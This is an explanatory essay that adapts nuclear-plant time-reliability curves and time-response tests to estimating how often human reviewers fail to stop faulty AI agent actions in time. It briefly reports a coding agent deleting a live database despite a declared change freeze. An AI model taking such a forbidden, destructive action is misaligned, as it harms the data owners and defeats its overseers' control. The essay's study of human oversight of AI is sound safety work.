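# Time-reliability curves from nuclear control rooms applied to human review of fast AI outputs

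## Why nuclear risk analysts tied human error to time

A time-reliability curve shows the probability that people have not yet responded correctly to a problem, plotted against the time since its first sign. Nuclear risk analysts drew the best-known curves in the early 1980s to estimate how often a control-room crew would fail to work out what was wrong with a reactor before the core was damaged.

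People who run AI systems now face a similar question. An AI agent can delete a database or send a payment in less time than a person needs to read what it is about to do, so some operators add a review step where a person can approve or stop the action. If the reviewer has ten seconds, someone has to estimate how likely the reviewer is to stop a faulty action in that time, and knowing that a human is in the loop isn't enough to do that. The nuclear curves seem an obvious source for this estimate, but whether they are suitable depends on their original purpose and assumptions.

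### The human number in a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways a plant could be damaged and estimates the frequency of each. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, list the equipment and people that could keep it from leading to core damage, and multiply the probabilities along each path. To account for the people, they need a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a defined task when the situation calls for it. The standard reference for HEPs is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), by Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann.

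In a toy event tree with invented numbers, a plant loses its main cooling-water supply once in ten years. A backup pump should then start automatically, but fails one time in a hundred. If it fails, the crew has to notice and start another pump by hand.

| Backup pump | Crew works out the problem | Crew starts the right pump | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts (0.99) | not needed | not needed | safe | 0.099 |
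| fails (0.01) | yes (0.95) | yes (0.99) | safe | 0.00094 |
| fails (0.01) | yes (0.95) | no (0.01) | damage | 0.0000095 |
| fails (0.01) | no (0.05) | never tried | damage | 0.00005 |

The two damage paths add up to about 0.00006 a year, or once in 17,000 years. If the crew's chance of failing to work out the problem drops from 0.05 to 0.005 and the hardware stays the same, damage comes about once in 67,000 years. An analyst who misjudges that one probability by a factor of ten can therefore misjudge the plant's risk by a factor of four.

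Real assessments do the same thing at much greater length. *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) multiplies the probability of a combination of failures that would damage the core by the probability that the crew does not recover from it in time. The same calculation for AI would multiply the probability of a faulty action by the probability that a human reviewer, as the last safeguard, does not stop it before it causes harm.

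### Diagnosis and execution

The table splits the crew's job into diagnosis and execution because the two fail in different ways. Diagnosis covers noticing that something is wrong, interpreting it and deciding what to do. Execution is physically carrying out that decision. Weston and colleagues treat diagnosis as over once the crew has settled on a course of action.

Execution errors are fairly ordinary slips, such as skipping a step in a procedure or turning the wrong switch in a row of identical ones. Analysts can list the possible slips from the panel and the procedure, then look up the probability of each in a table. Distance also matters, and one simplified guide that Weston and colleagues surveyed allowed ten extra minutes for any action outside the control room.

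Diagnosis gives analysts much less to observe than execution does, and it is the part to which they applied time-reliability curves. It is also nearly all of an AI reviewer's job, since pressing "block" takes negligible time. It is still worth checking whether a borrowed curve's times cover diagnosis, execution or both. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998), an expert group's survey of these methods, criticizes the French utility EdF for not clearly separating diagnosis time from execution time when describing its own curves.

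### Three Mile Island and the turn to time

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear plants, mostly covered execution errors. Its analysts asked how likely operators were to fail to take a particular action in a handful of cases. An official review in 1978 found that this treatment of human error had too little data, had trouble with time scales, and left out the possibility that a crew might fix the problem.

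The accident at Three Mile Island happened six months later. According to *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), the crew misunderstood the state of the plant and shut off all injection of water into the reactor's cooling system. The operators did what they meant to do, but for a mistaken reason, and a table of missed steps and misread dials doesn't cover that kind of error. Over the following years the field turned to errors of diagnosis.

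To estimate the chance that a crew would misunderstand an emergency, analysts studying the Oconee plant in South Carolina asked operators how likely they were to mistake one kind of accident for another. They arranged the answers in a "confusion matrix". Robert Hall, Joseph Fragola and John Wreathall instead used two tools in *Post Event Human Decision Errors*, a 1982 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) known in the field as NUREG/CR-3010. The operator action tree is a small event tree for the crew alone, with branches for noticing the indications, interpreting them correctly and acting in time. The time-reliability curve gives the probability for the interpretation branch, and its only input is how long the crew has.

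The NRC's *PRA Procedures Guide* of 1983 describes how analysts used the pair on the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Available time runs from the start of the accident to the moment when a response would come too late, and the guide calls it "the major variable affecting performance". The curve applies to the whole control-room team, so the analysts did not separately calculate the chance of one operator catching another's mistake. The analysis team, which included people from engineering psychology, systems engineering and plant operations, set the curve's points by judgment. They drew a band extending a factor of ten on either side of the best estimate, so a reading of 0.01 stands for anything from 0.001 to 0.1, and they meant the band to hold only the middle 80 per cent of crews. They left out the first few minutes because behaviour then seemed too uncertain to model.

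That last choice mattered little for the nuclear analysts. Forester and colleagues note that most light-water reactors give their crews minutes to hours to respond, while some aircraft and train accidents are over in seconds, too quickly for any response to succeed. But a reviewer with ten seconds works entirely within the part of the curve that its makers left blank.

Analysts tied human error to time partly because they assumed that a crew with more time for diagnosis is more likely to detect and correct its mistakes. Such a crew sees more readings and can notice that its first idea was wrong. Forester and colleagues describe the operator action tree as resting on this assumption. Taken to its limit, it implies that any crew will eventually get the diagnosis right.

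It is fairly safe to infer that the other reason was convenience. Engineers already ran computer models of how fast a reactor heats up, so they knew how long a crew would have to act. Analysts could use that time to estimate the chance of human error without modeling what the operators were thinking.

The idea predated the Three Mile Island accident, which gave analysts a pressing use for it. A 1975 method for gas-cooled reactors, which the NRC guide also describes, assumed that the chance of a correct response starts at zero and rises with time, and that operators who see their first action fall short will try another.

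The 1982 curve was based on expert judgement, and a study at the simulator for the LaSalle plant in Illinois gives some reason to doubt such judgement. Weston and colleagues had instructors and operators rate how hard various emergencies were to recognise and evaluate, then compared the ratings with the times that crews took. The ratings were inconsistent with one another and had little or no relation to the times. Because the participants rated difficulty rather than failure probability, the result doesn't refute the 1982 curve, but it does suggest that experienced people are poor at guessing how long a diagnosis takes.

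### Response times and the lognormal distribution

To compute anything from a curve one needs a starting point, a typical time and a spread.

The time window runs from the cue, which is the alarm, reading or other signal that starts the clock, to the last moment at which a correct response still prevents the harm. Choosing the cue can be difficult. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, gives the example of a crew dealing with a leak of cooling water, who will eventually have to switch the pumps from a storage tank to the sump at the bottom of the building. An alarm sounds when it is time to switch, but trained operators have been expecting to do so since the leak began, so starting the clock at the alarm or at the leak would be equally wrong.

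The typical time is the median response time, written T½, by which half of crews have responded correctly. The spread needs more care, because response times are lopsided. Nobody responds in less than no time, most crews take some ordinary number of minutes, and a few take very much longer. A lognormal distribution has this shape: take the logarithm of every response time and the results fall on the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms is sigma (σ). The probability that a crew has still not responded at time t is then

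P(T > t) = 1 − Φ( ln(t / T½) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistics table or spreadsheet. Evaluated at the end of the time window, this is the non-response probability.

In an example with a median of 5 minutes, a sigma of 0.69 keeps the arithmetic easy. It is about the natural logarithm of 2, so each doubling of the time moves one standard deviation along the bell curve.

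| Time since the cue | Multiple of T½ | Probability of no correct response yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 min | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 5 min | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 min | 2 | 0.16 |
| 20 min | 4 | 0.023 |
| 40 min | 8 | 0.0013 |
| 160 min | 32 | 0.0000003 |

Sigma matters as much as the median. If sigma rises to 1.0 and the median stays at 5 minutes, the probability of running out of time with a 20-minute limit rises from 0.023 to 0.083. Two groups of reviewers with the same median time can therefore differ nearly fourfold in how often they run out of time.

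Analysts adjust such figures with performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as training, stress or display quality that make people perform better or worse. Users of the operator action tree multiplied the failure probability, usually by 2 to 5, when the right action was one that operators had been trained to avoid. The gas-reactor method instead lengthened the response time by 10 to 20 per cent for stress. In the example above, a 20 per cent longer median nearly doubles the failure probability at 20 minutes, from 0.023 to 0.041, because 20 minutes is in the tail of the distribution.

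The failure rate in the last row of the table, three in ten million, is too low to be believable for any human task. Dougherty calls such estimates incredibly low and reports that Wreathall cut his curve off at a failure probability of 0.00001. The gas-reactor analysts were more cautious and capped the probability of success at between 0.99 and 0.9999. EdF's curves, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tabulates them, stop falling at a failure probability of 0.005, or 0.03 for the slowest curve. All of these analysts accepted that more time would not prevent every failure, but their floors differ by a factor of up to 3,000. For a reviewer of AI output, the corresponding floor is the time-independent miss share, the fraction of faults the reviewer would miss however long the review lasted. Response-time curves don't include this fraction, so someone has to measure it separately.

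The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) points out that a simple time-reliability correlation uses time as a proxy for every underlying cause of error, so it is the wrong tool, by itself, for finding out why people fail. That seems right. A curve borrowed for the review of AI outputs might give a rough idea of how much a longer window would help, but it can't show whether the reviewer's trouble is a bad display, too little training or faults that are hard to recognize.

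Since 1982, analysts have relied mainly on three time-reliability models. Swain's nominal diagnosis curve, from the Sandia handbook, is a single curve based on expert judgment, with time in minutes. The human cognitive reliability (HCR) model has three curves, one for each of three kinds of mental work, and measures time in multiples of the median response time. A lognormal curve followed the operator reliability experiments of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body. It uses HCR's scaling, and its spread comes from crews in simulators. It has replaced HCR, which EPRI no longer recommends.

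## Working out how much time a reviewer has

Before reading a probability off any of these curves, an analyst has to work out how much time people have. If a crew is said to have 40 minutes, only part of that time is available for thinking, because the 40 minutes usually run from the start of the accident, when nobody yet knows that anything is wrong, to the point where it is too late to help.

### Counting back from the harm

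The analyst starts with the moment when the harm becomes irreversible and subtracts the time the remedy needs to work. The result is the last useful moment to respond, when the time window closes. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a report by Bott and Haas from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of a standby pump that sends cooling water to a heat exchanger. The temperature takes a while to fall after the pump starts, so the operator has to turn the switch well before the temperature reaches its limit.

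Some of the window goes on noticing the cue and some on carrying out the decision. The rest is for diagnosis:

time for diagnosis = last useful moment − time of cue − time to notice − time to act

In *Determining Cue Presentation Time for Diagnosis Error Probability of THERP-like Methods*, a 2020 conference paper, Kim and Kim calculate how long a crew has for diagnosis in the APR1400, a Korean reactor. When the steam generators no longer remove enough heat, the crew has to start "feed and bleed" cooling, which means pumping water into the reactor and venting steam. In one scenario the crew has 40 minutes from the start of the accident to do this. The first cue, the steam generators running dry, comes at minute 25. Kim and Kim allow one minute to recognise it and one to carry out the action, which leaves 13 minutes for diagnosis.

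Swain's curve takes those 13 minutes as its input. Kim and Kim point out that the later lognormal method instead compares the time crews need with the total time available. If the response times behind a curve already include the time to carry out the action, also subtracting that time from the window would count it twice.

With software, the timeline can end later than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which proposes rules for dividing security work between AI and people, describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The data could be recovered from a stored snapshot, so the harm would have become irreversible only when the last usable snapshot was gone. By contrast, an email containing a customer's password can't be undone once the recipient has read it, so a reviewer can prevent that harm only before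 the agent sends the email.

### When the clock starts

It is often hard to decide when to start the clock. In Dougherty's example of a leaking reactor, neither the leak nor the later alarm was the right starting point. Kim and Kim's crews also get two cues, first when the steam generators run dry and later when a pilot valve opens for the first time. An analyst could defend starting from either, and the choice can matter a great deal. The probabilities below come from K-HRA, a Korean method that uses a curve of Swain's type.

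| Scenario | Diagnosis time from dry steam generators | Error probability | Diagnosis time from valve opening | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 min | 0.00066 | 23 min | 0.024 |
| B | 439 min | 0.00020 | 43 min | 0.0026 |
| C | 38 min | 0.0039 | 33 min | 0.0062 |
| D | 13 min | 0.11 | 8 min | 0.20 |

In scenario A the same crew, plant and accident give error probabilities that differ by a factor of 36.

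Kim and Kim propose counting the available time from the earlier cue only if the crew would still have it in mind when it recognises the later one. They estimate how long a cue stays in mind as the 95th percentile of the time the crew takes to work through the procedure between the two cues, to allow for slow crews. For lognormal times, this is T½ × exp(1.645σ), where T½ is the median. In scenario A, the median is 23 minutes and σ is 0.34, which gives about 40 minutes. The crew would therefore keep the first cue, at minute 205, in mind until about minute 245. It wouldn't recognise the second cue, the valve, until minute 269, so the available time starts at the valve. In scenario C, the cues are five minutes apart and the available time starts at the first.

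Two analysts who follow this rule with the same inputs will get the same answer. But because the rule is all-or-nothing, a small change in its inputs can change the result greatly. Kim and Kim also quote a sigma of 0.57 for conventional control rooms. With that figure, the first cue in scenario A would last until about minute 264, and a procedure that took 26 minutes instead of 23 would extend it past minute 269. Those three extra minutes would reduce the estimated error probability 36-fold. Kim and Kim assumed the durations in their example and did not test the rule on crews, so it is best to treat the rule as a convention.

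A person reviewing an AI agent may also get several cues: the agent's initial plan, a notification, and the screen showing the action. The cautious choice is to measure the reviewer's time from the last of these, because a reviewer who approved a plan ten minutes ago may have forgotten the details. Even that cue signals only that an action is waiting, and a faulty action can look just like a sound one.

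### Three review steps

The same subtraction works for AI, though what closes the window depends on how the review step works. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose an agent asks permission to make a payment and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this kind of check action gating. The payment can't do any harm while the agent waits, so the system's designer sets the reviewer's deadline, whereas the physics of the plant sets a reactor crew's.

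Now suppose the agent makes the payment at once and the bank accepts cancellations for ten minutes. The notification arrives after one minute and the reviewer sees it two minutes later. Logging in and cancelling takes a minute, and the bank needs another minute to process the request.

In the last case, an agent changes 600 customer records overnight and finishes at 6 a.m. At 6 p.m. the records feed into a billing run that nobody can reverse. The reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., and restoring the old records would take an hour.

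| | Payment awaiting approval | Payment open to cancellation | 600 changed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| From request or action to deadline | 60 s | 10 min | 12 h |
| Before the reviewer sees it | 15 s | 3 min | 3 h |
| To act, and for the act to take effect | 3 s | 2 min | 1 h |
| Left for diagnosis | 42 s | 5 min | 8 h, or 48 s per record |

The batch is the easiest of the three cases to misread. The reviewer has eight hours for 600 records, which leaves 48 seconds for each one, assuming no breaks. Reading the curve at eight hours instead of 48 seconds would wrongly give a tiny chance of failure. If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer gets through 240 records and the other 360 go into the billing run unread. Mitchell and colleagues recommend presenting a finished unit of work as one batch so that a person can judge related changes together. That may well make each check better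 or quicker, but the analyst still has to divide the time by the number of separate judgements.

### What a late answer costs

Every review step has a default on expiry, which is what happens to the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. The designer can choose whether the payment awaiting approval runs or is blocked by default. In the other two cases, the agent has already acted, so the action stands unless the reviewer answers in time.

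Say an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are faulty, and the reviewer fails to answer 30 per cent of them in time, whether or not they are faulty. If unanswered requests run when the time expires, 6 faulty actions go ahead unread, along with 294 sound ones. If unanswered requests are blocked, the 6 faulty actions do no harm, but the 294 sound ones are held up. The non-response probability is 0.3 under both defaults, but under the first it is the chance that a faulty action goes ahead unread, while under the second it mostly measures delay. The reviewer may also approve some of the other 14 faulty actions in time, and neither default prevents that.

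Blocking on expiry also makes the length of the window much less critical to safety. Extending it from 60 seconds to an hour mainly slows the work. If outputs run by default, a longer window gives the reviewer more time to catch a fault, but any fault the reviewer doesn't respond to still goes through.

Blocking isn't always the safe choice, though. Ghanem's examples of decisions that can't wait for a person include quarantining a computer that is leaking data. If an agent asks to do that and nobody answers, a block lets the leak continue. So a single default is unlikely to suit every action an agent takes.

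### Machine speed: the port of Bun

So far each reviewer has had one request or one finished batch to review. Agents can also produce work continuously. Mitchell and colleagues describe users facing a stream of actions and outputs "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them".

A recent software project illustrates the rates involved. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the job took 11 days with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. Over eleven eight-hour days, or 5,280 minutes, that averages about 100 lines of source a minute, or one every 0.6 seconds. Claude actually worked around the clock, so its average was 34 lines a minute, but Sumner puts the peak at about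 1,300.

These production rates don't show how anyone reviewed the code. Sumner describes the review separately. Two more copies of Claude examined each change, and an existing test suite with more than a million checks ran against the result. Sumner spent much of his time watching whether the AI reviewers caught discrepancies, and he changed their instructions when something went wrong. He also read a lot of the code himself. The same Bun post lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation broke them, all since fixed.

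The time window was also far longer than 0.6 seconds a line because, as Sumner points out, merging the new code into the project was not the same as releasing it. The merge came on 14 May, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began shipping with the Rust version on 17 June. For users of that tool, the window after the merge was therefore 34 days. A person reading ten lines a minute (an invented pace) for eight hours on each of those days would still cover only about 163,000 lines, less than a third of the original source.

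### Time tests without a curve

Long before they had time-reliability curves, nuclear designers used a rule of thumb called the "ten-minute rule" to decide whether operators would have enough time to act. Under this rule, a design could not rely on operators for any required safety action in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas found no written basis for it, and designers often used other figures. In 1973 a group at the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began turning the rule into a standard, known in draft as ANSI N660. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, voted against the first draft and suggested margins as long as an hour.

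Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) detail the draft's two time tests in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*. The first reserves a margin after the alarm for the crew to get over the shock, work out what has happened and plan a response. Automatic systems have to start any protective action needed during that time. In the 1976 draft, the margin was 10 minutes for the milder and more frequent accidents and 20 for the rest. The second test allows at least 45 seconds for each control the operator has to work, including a check that it has responded. Later sequences of actions also get some extra time for diagnosis.

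In an invented example, a severe accident reaches its design limit after 30 minutes. The first alarm sounds at minute 1 and the cooling takes 4 minutes to work, which leaves 25 minutes for the crew to respond. A response with five manipulations needs 23¾ minutes (20 plus 3¾), so the designer may leave it to the crew. A response with seven needs 25¼ minutes, so the designer has to automate the action or alter the plant to gain time. The designer doesn't use a human error probability to decide this.

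When the time test fails, the designer automates the protection. For an AI agent, the counterpart would be an automatic block, a spending cap or a rollback, so a failed time test doesn't justify letting the agent run without a check. The NRC's *Item B-17*, a record of its search for a time criterion, shows why designers might prefer automatic protection. Its 1982 analysis assumed, for a rough cost estimate, that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands and trained operators about once in 100 in the stressful early period.

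The drafting group admitted that it had no data to justify its margins, and the NRC paid Oak Ridge to collect some. Beare and colleagues ran 24 groups of operators from three utilities through ten emergencies in a boiling water reactor simulator, whose computer recorded their actions. The crews generally responded within the intervals in the draft. But their response times did not vary systematically with the severity of the accident, although severity was the reason the draft gave some accidents longer margins. Crews with more combined experience were slightly faster.

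That moderately supports the overall size of the margins but doesn't support the way the draft graded them. Even the moderate support is weaker than it sounds. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, explain that the programme stopped the clock at the first correct action, so a crew could respond in time and still not finish. Beare and colleagues also found, from limited data, that operators left out more than 5 per cent of required actions, which a time test can't detect.

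Beare and colleagues doubted the timeline itself, which assumes that a crew diagnoses first and acts afterwards. Operators often respond to a symptom before they understand it and use the plant's reaction to work out the cause, so subtracting the time to act removes some of the time in which the crew is still learning. This objection is weaker for a person reviewing AI outputs who can only approve or block an action, and stronger for one who can run part of the action and look at the result.

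By the end of the programme, Oak Ridge had moved away from fixed times. Its final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, proposed a computer model that predicts a probability distribution for the time a crew takes to finish correctly. The standard, published as ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), kept its time tests. It sets minimum times for deciding whether operators may do a job or whether the designer must automate it or redesign the system.

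According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), ANS-58.8 also requires that a design rely on an operator only where one error in one manipulation would not breach the design's safety requirements. Many AI review steps would fail this rule however much time the reviewer had, because one mistaken press of "approve" is enough to let an irreversible action through.

The same notice gives an example of an optimistic timeline. The operator of the Salem plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling from one water supply to another and assumed that crews had 11.3 minutes. The NRC found too little evidence that they could finish in time in the worst case, when a particular valve fails to close. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The analysis also allowed no time for operators'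 errors. A team that times its human reviewers only on well-formed requests could easily repeat this mistake.

In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC, recalled that five years earlier it had opposed relying on the 1994 edition of the standard because it could not review the technical basis. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training and procedures. The standard is still in use, and ANS reaffirmed the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), in 2024. The scope note of the 1994 edition, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the intervals as minimum values for design and rules out using them to set actual operator times. The standard's figures of 20 minutes and 45 seconds are therefore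 unsuitable as estimates of a reviewer's response time.

The form of the test carries over to AI better than the numbers do. Ghanem proposes comparing the decision window with the time a competent person needs for the review. If the window is shorter, a person can't realistically approve each action. The machine may then act alone only within limits that a named person has set in advance, normally on reversible actions, and with an audit afterwards. Otherwise it should not have the power to take the action. Ghanem argues for this rule from earlier research and reports no trial of it.

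In the payment example, a reviewer who needs 90 seconds and has 42 clearly fails the test, even without a curve. A pass is harder to interpret. Ghanem suggests tracking the median review time against the window, but if the two are equal, half the reviews will run out of time. With the sigma of 0.69 used earlier, the window has to be four times the median before that share falls to about 2 per cent.

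## Reading Swain's nominal diagnosis curve

Swain's nominal diagnosis curve gives the probability that diagnosis will fail in the time left for it, whereas a time test gives a designer only a pass or a fail. Swain and Guttmann published the curve in the 1983 handbook from Sandia National Laboratories, as part of THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). "Nominal" means that the curve is a general estimate, which an analyst then adjusts for the plant or the accident.

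Gore, Dukelow and colleagues (1995), in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure Using Simulator Examination Results*, reprint the final edition's table. For a single emergency it has these values, to which the last column adds the arithmetic:

| Minutes since the signal | Median probability of no correct diagnosis | Error factor | Lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
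| 1 | 1.0 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 to 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 | 30 | 0.0000003 to 0.0003 |

Anyone tracing these numbers needs the final edition, which explains the curve in Chapter 12. The draft that Sandia National Laboratories circulated in October 1980 has no table of diagnosis against time, and its Chapter 12 is about manual controls.

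Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, divide the median error probability by the error factor to get the 5th percentile of a lognormal distribution, and multiply the two to get the 95th. The distribution describes how far the error probability might vary from one situation to another, so its spread is separate from sigma, which describes response times.

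The choice of medians matters when an analyst multiplies probabilities along a path. The NRC's guidance on good practice recommends means, which are higher than medians in a lognormal distribution because of its long upper tail. The ratio of mean to median is exp(s²/2), where s is the logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. This ratio is 2.7 for an error factor of 10 and 8.5 for an error factor of 30. The 60-minute row therefore has a median of 0.0001 but a mean of about 0.0008.

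### What one row means

According to the 20-minute row, if 100 control-room teams faced the same kind of emergency, about one would still not have diagnosed it correctly 20 minutes after the signal. The signal must be compelling, usually a pattern of alarms, and the table assumes that the crew will certainly notice that something is wrong.

The 0.01 is a joint probability for the whole team, as on the 1982 curve. Bell and Swain point out that this distinguishes the curve from the handbook's other models of human performance. The table has no column for one person working alone, though many people review AI outputs that way.

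Each value covers diagnosis only, so the analyst adds the chance of error in carrying out the action. In an example that Gore and colleagues reprint, a crew has 30 minutes to deal with an emergency, and someone needs 10 minutes to reach the diesel generator room and operate a switch. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, and the nominal curve gives a failure probability of 0.01 for that time.

For execution, the same procedure assigns a 0.02 probability of error to a routine step under moderately high stress, and a 0.2 probability that a second person checking the step misses the mistake. The product, 0.004, is the execution failure probability for each such step, so a response with one step has a total failure probability of 0.014. With 60 minutes for diagnosis the total would be 0.0041, nearly all of it from execution, so more thinking time would hardly reduce it further.

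The NRC points out that the curve covers only a crew's failure to reach the right diagnosis in time, and leaves out what happens when a crew acts on a wrong one. A crew that confidently shuts off a pump it needs can do more damage than a crew that is still puzzled.

### Choosing a curve

Analysts can also use the lower and upper bounds as curves, and the handbook has rules for choosing between them. An analyst uses the upper curve if training doesn't cover the event, if operators have practised it only while first qualifying for their licences, or if interviews show that some operators don't know the pattern of alarms it produces.

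The lower curve applies only if the event is a recognised classic, such as the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators have practised it in their regular simulator retraining. All of them must also be able to describe the pattern in an interview and know what to do or which procedure to open. Every other event gets the middle curve.

At 20 minutes, the three curves give probabilities of failed diagnosis of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best and worst prepared crews therefore differ by a factor of 100, the same as the difference between having 10 minutes and having 30 on the middle curve. By these rules, a reviewer who has never practised on the kind of fault in question starts on the upper curve, where the probability of failure is still 1.0 after 10 minutes.

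In this arrangement, the bounds represent both uncertainty about the estimate and the effect of practice, which an analyst can determine. An analyst who moves to another curve therefore has to put new bounds around the new value.

The handbook also contains a screening curve, which gives higher probabilities than the nominal curve and is only for a first pass. In the toy event tree with the cooling-water pump, the crew had a 0.05 chance of failing to diagnose the problem. Suppose an analyst replaces that with a deliberately pessimistic value of 0.5, invented for this example. Damage from a missed diagnosis would then occur once in 2,000 years instead of once in 20,000. If that is still negligible compared with the plant's other risks, the analyst doesn't need to analyze the crew's diagnosis in more detail. Otherwise, the analyst replaces the screening value with one from the nominal curve.

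According to the NRC, most values in a typical plant analysis are screening values, usually above 0.01, because the full method takes so much work. Even if each value is cautious, their product may not be. Two screening values of 0.05 on the same path multiply to 0.0025, even though a crew confused enough to make the first mistake may well make the second. The handbook sets no minimum for such products.

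### When a second event arrives

The table has extra columns for overlapping emergencies. They apply when the signal for another event arrives while the crew is still diagnosing the first or planning a response to it. As a working rule, the analyst takes this to mean within ten minutes.

| Minutes since the event's own signal | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
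| 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Each further event moves the curve ten minutes to the right. A crew with 20 minutes to diagnose a second event has the same probability as one with ten minutes to diagnose a first event. The third column also applies to the fourth and later events. If the crew has finished with the first event before the next signal comes, the analyst goes back to the first column.

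For later events, the table also no longer has the analyst assume that the crew will notice. The analyst adds the chance of failing to act on an alarm, which depends on how many are sounding at once. For a single alarm it is 0.0001. When ten sound together, the average chance of failing to act on any one of them is 0.05, and with more than 40 it is 0.25.

If an AI agent commits several faults in a minute, the rule, taken literally, gives the reviewer no credit in the first 20 minutes for the third fault or any later one. That is probably too crude to be useful, because the ten-minute steps are round figures for a reactor crew interrupted in the middle of a diagnosis. A reviewer with a queue of short, separate checks is closer to the case of the 600 changed records, where the analyst divides the available time by the number of checks.

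### Swain's shorter procedure

THERP takes a trained specialist a long time to apply. Swain's *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program* (1987) offers a shortened version, ASEP, for engineers with little help from human-reliability experts. Four analysts tried it at four plants before Swain finished it.

ASEP keeps the nominal table but changes the rules for using it. Several of these rules determine how much time the analyst subtracts from the limit before reading the curve. If the crew needs a written procedure, the analyst allows five minutes after the diagnosis for the crew to begin. The analyst then allows one minute for each control on the main panels and two for each control elsewhere in the control room. If operators estimate how long an action takes, the analyst doubles their estimate. With a 30-minute limit, a written procedure and three controls on the main panels, 22 minutes remain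 for diagnosis.

The largest new credit is for symptom-oriented procedures, which tell operators how to respond to readings, such as falling pressure, without first having to name the accident. If the procedures are well designed, cover the event, and are part of operators' training, the analyst may use the lower curve, but only for the share of operators who would follow the procedure rather than rely on memory. If that share is unknown, ASEP sets it at one half. At 20 minutes this gives 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055, so the credit cuts the nominal 0.01 by slightly less than half.

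Under ASEP, the curve does not apply in two situations. If the instruments are misleading or don't support a diagnosis, the failure probability for the whole response is 1.0, however much time the crew has. This rule would apply to an approval screen on which a faulty AI action looks exactly like a sound one. The second situation is when a crew has practised an event so often that it recognises the pattern at once, in which case an analyst may ignore diagnosis errors. Swain wanted a full written justification for this, because it is easy to be too optimistic about how people will behave in an accident nobody expects.

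Gore and colleagues checked ASEP against operators' simulator examinations, but only for steps after the diagnosis, so their results don't bear on the curve.

### Where the numbers came from

The medians fall by exact powers of ten at round numbers of minutes, which suggests judgement more than measurement. The NRC's review confirms that although Swain and Guttmann drew on simulator exercises, experiments and human performance in other industries, the curve is essentially their own expert judgement. *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room* (Jung and Lee, 2019), which compares the curve with the performance of Korean crews, also traces it to expert judgement guided by some simulator data from Oak Ridge and General Physics, a training company.

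According to the NRC, Swain and Guttmann called the bounding curves "speculative" and time-reliability curves in general "stop-gap" models. Swain later wrote that curves from simulator data should replace them once such data existed. Bell and Swain add that the handbook's bounds are subjective and not statistical confidence limits. They also concede that they had relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, which are the errors this curve covers.

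Simulator exercises on the scale of Oak Ridge's boiling water reactor series could inform the top of Swain's table, but they can't have settled anything from 30 minutes onwards. With 24 groups and ten emergencies, the Oak Ridge series came to 240 runs at most. If a series of independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at 95 per cent confidence. Even 240 successes would therefore show only that the failure rate was below about 0.0125, roughly the value at 20 minutes. Showing that it was below 0.0001, the value at 60 minutes, would take 30,000 runs without a failure.

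The shape of the tail is also a judgement, and a fairly cautious one, because Swain and Guttmann's curve flattens at long times where a lognormal keeps falling. A lognormal curve drawn through the 10- and 20-minute rows has a median response time of 4.3 minutes and a sigma of 0.66. At 30 minutes it gives a failure probability of 0.0017, close to the table's 0.001. At 60 minutes it gives 0.00003, about a third of the table's value. At 1,500 minutes it gives less than one in a billion billion, while the table still has 0.00001.

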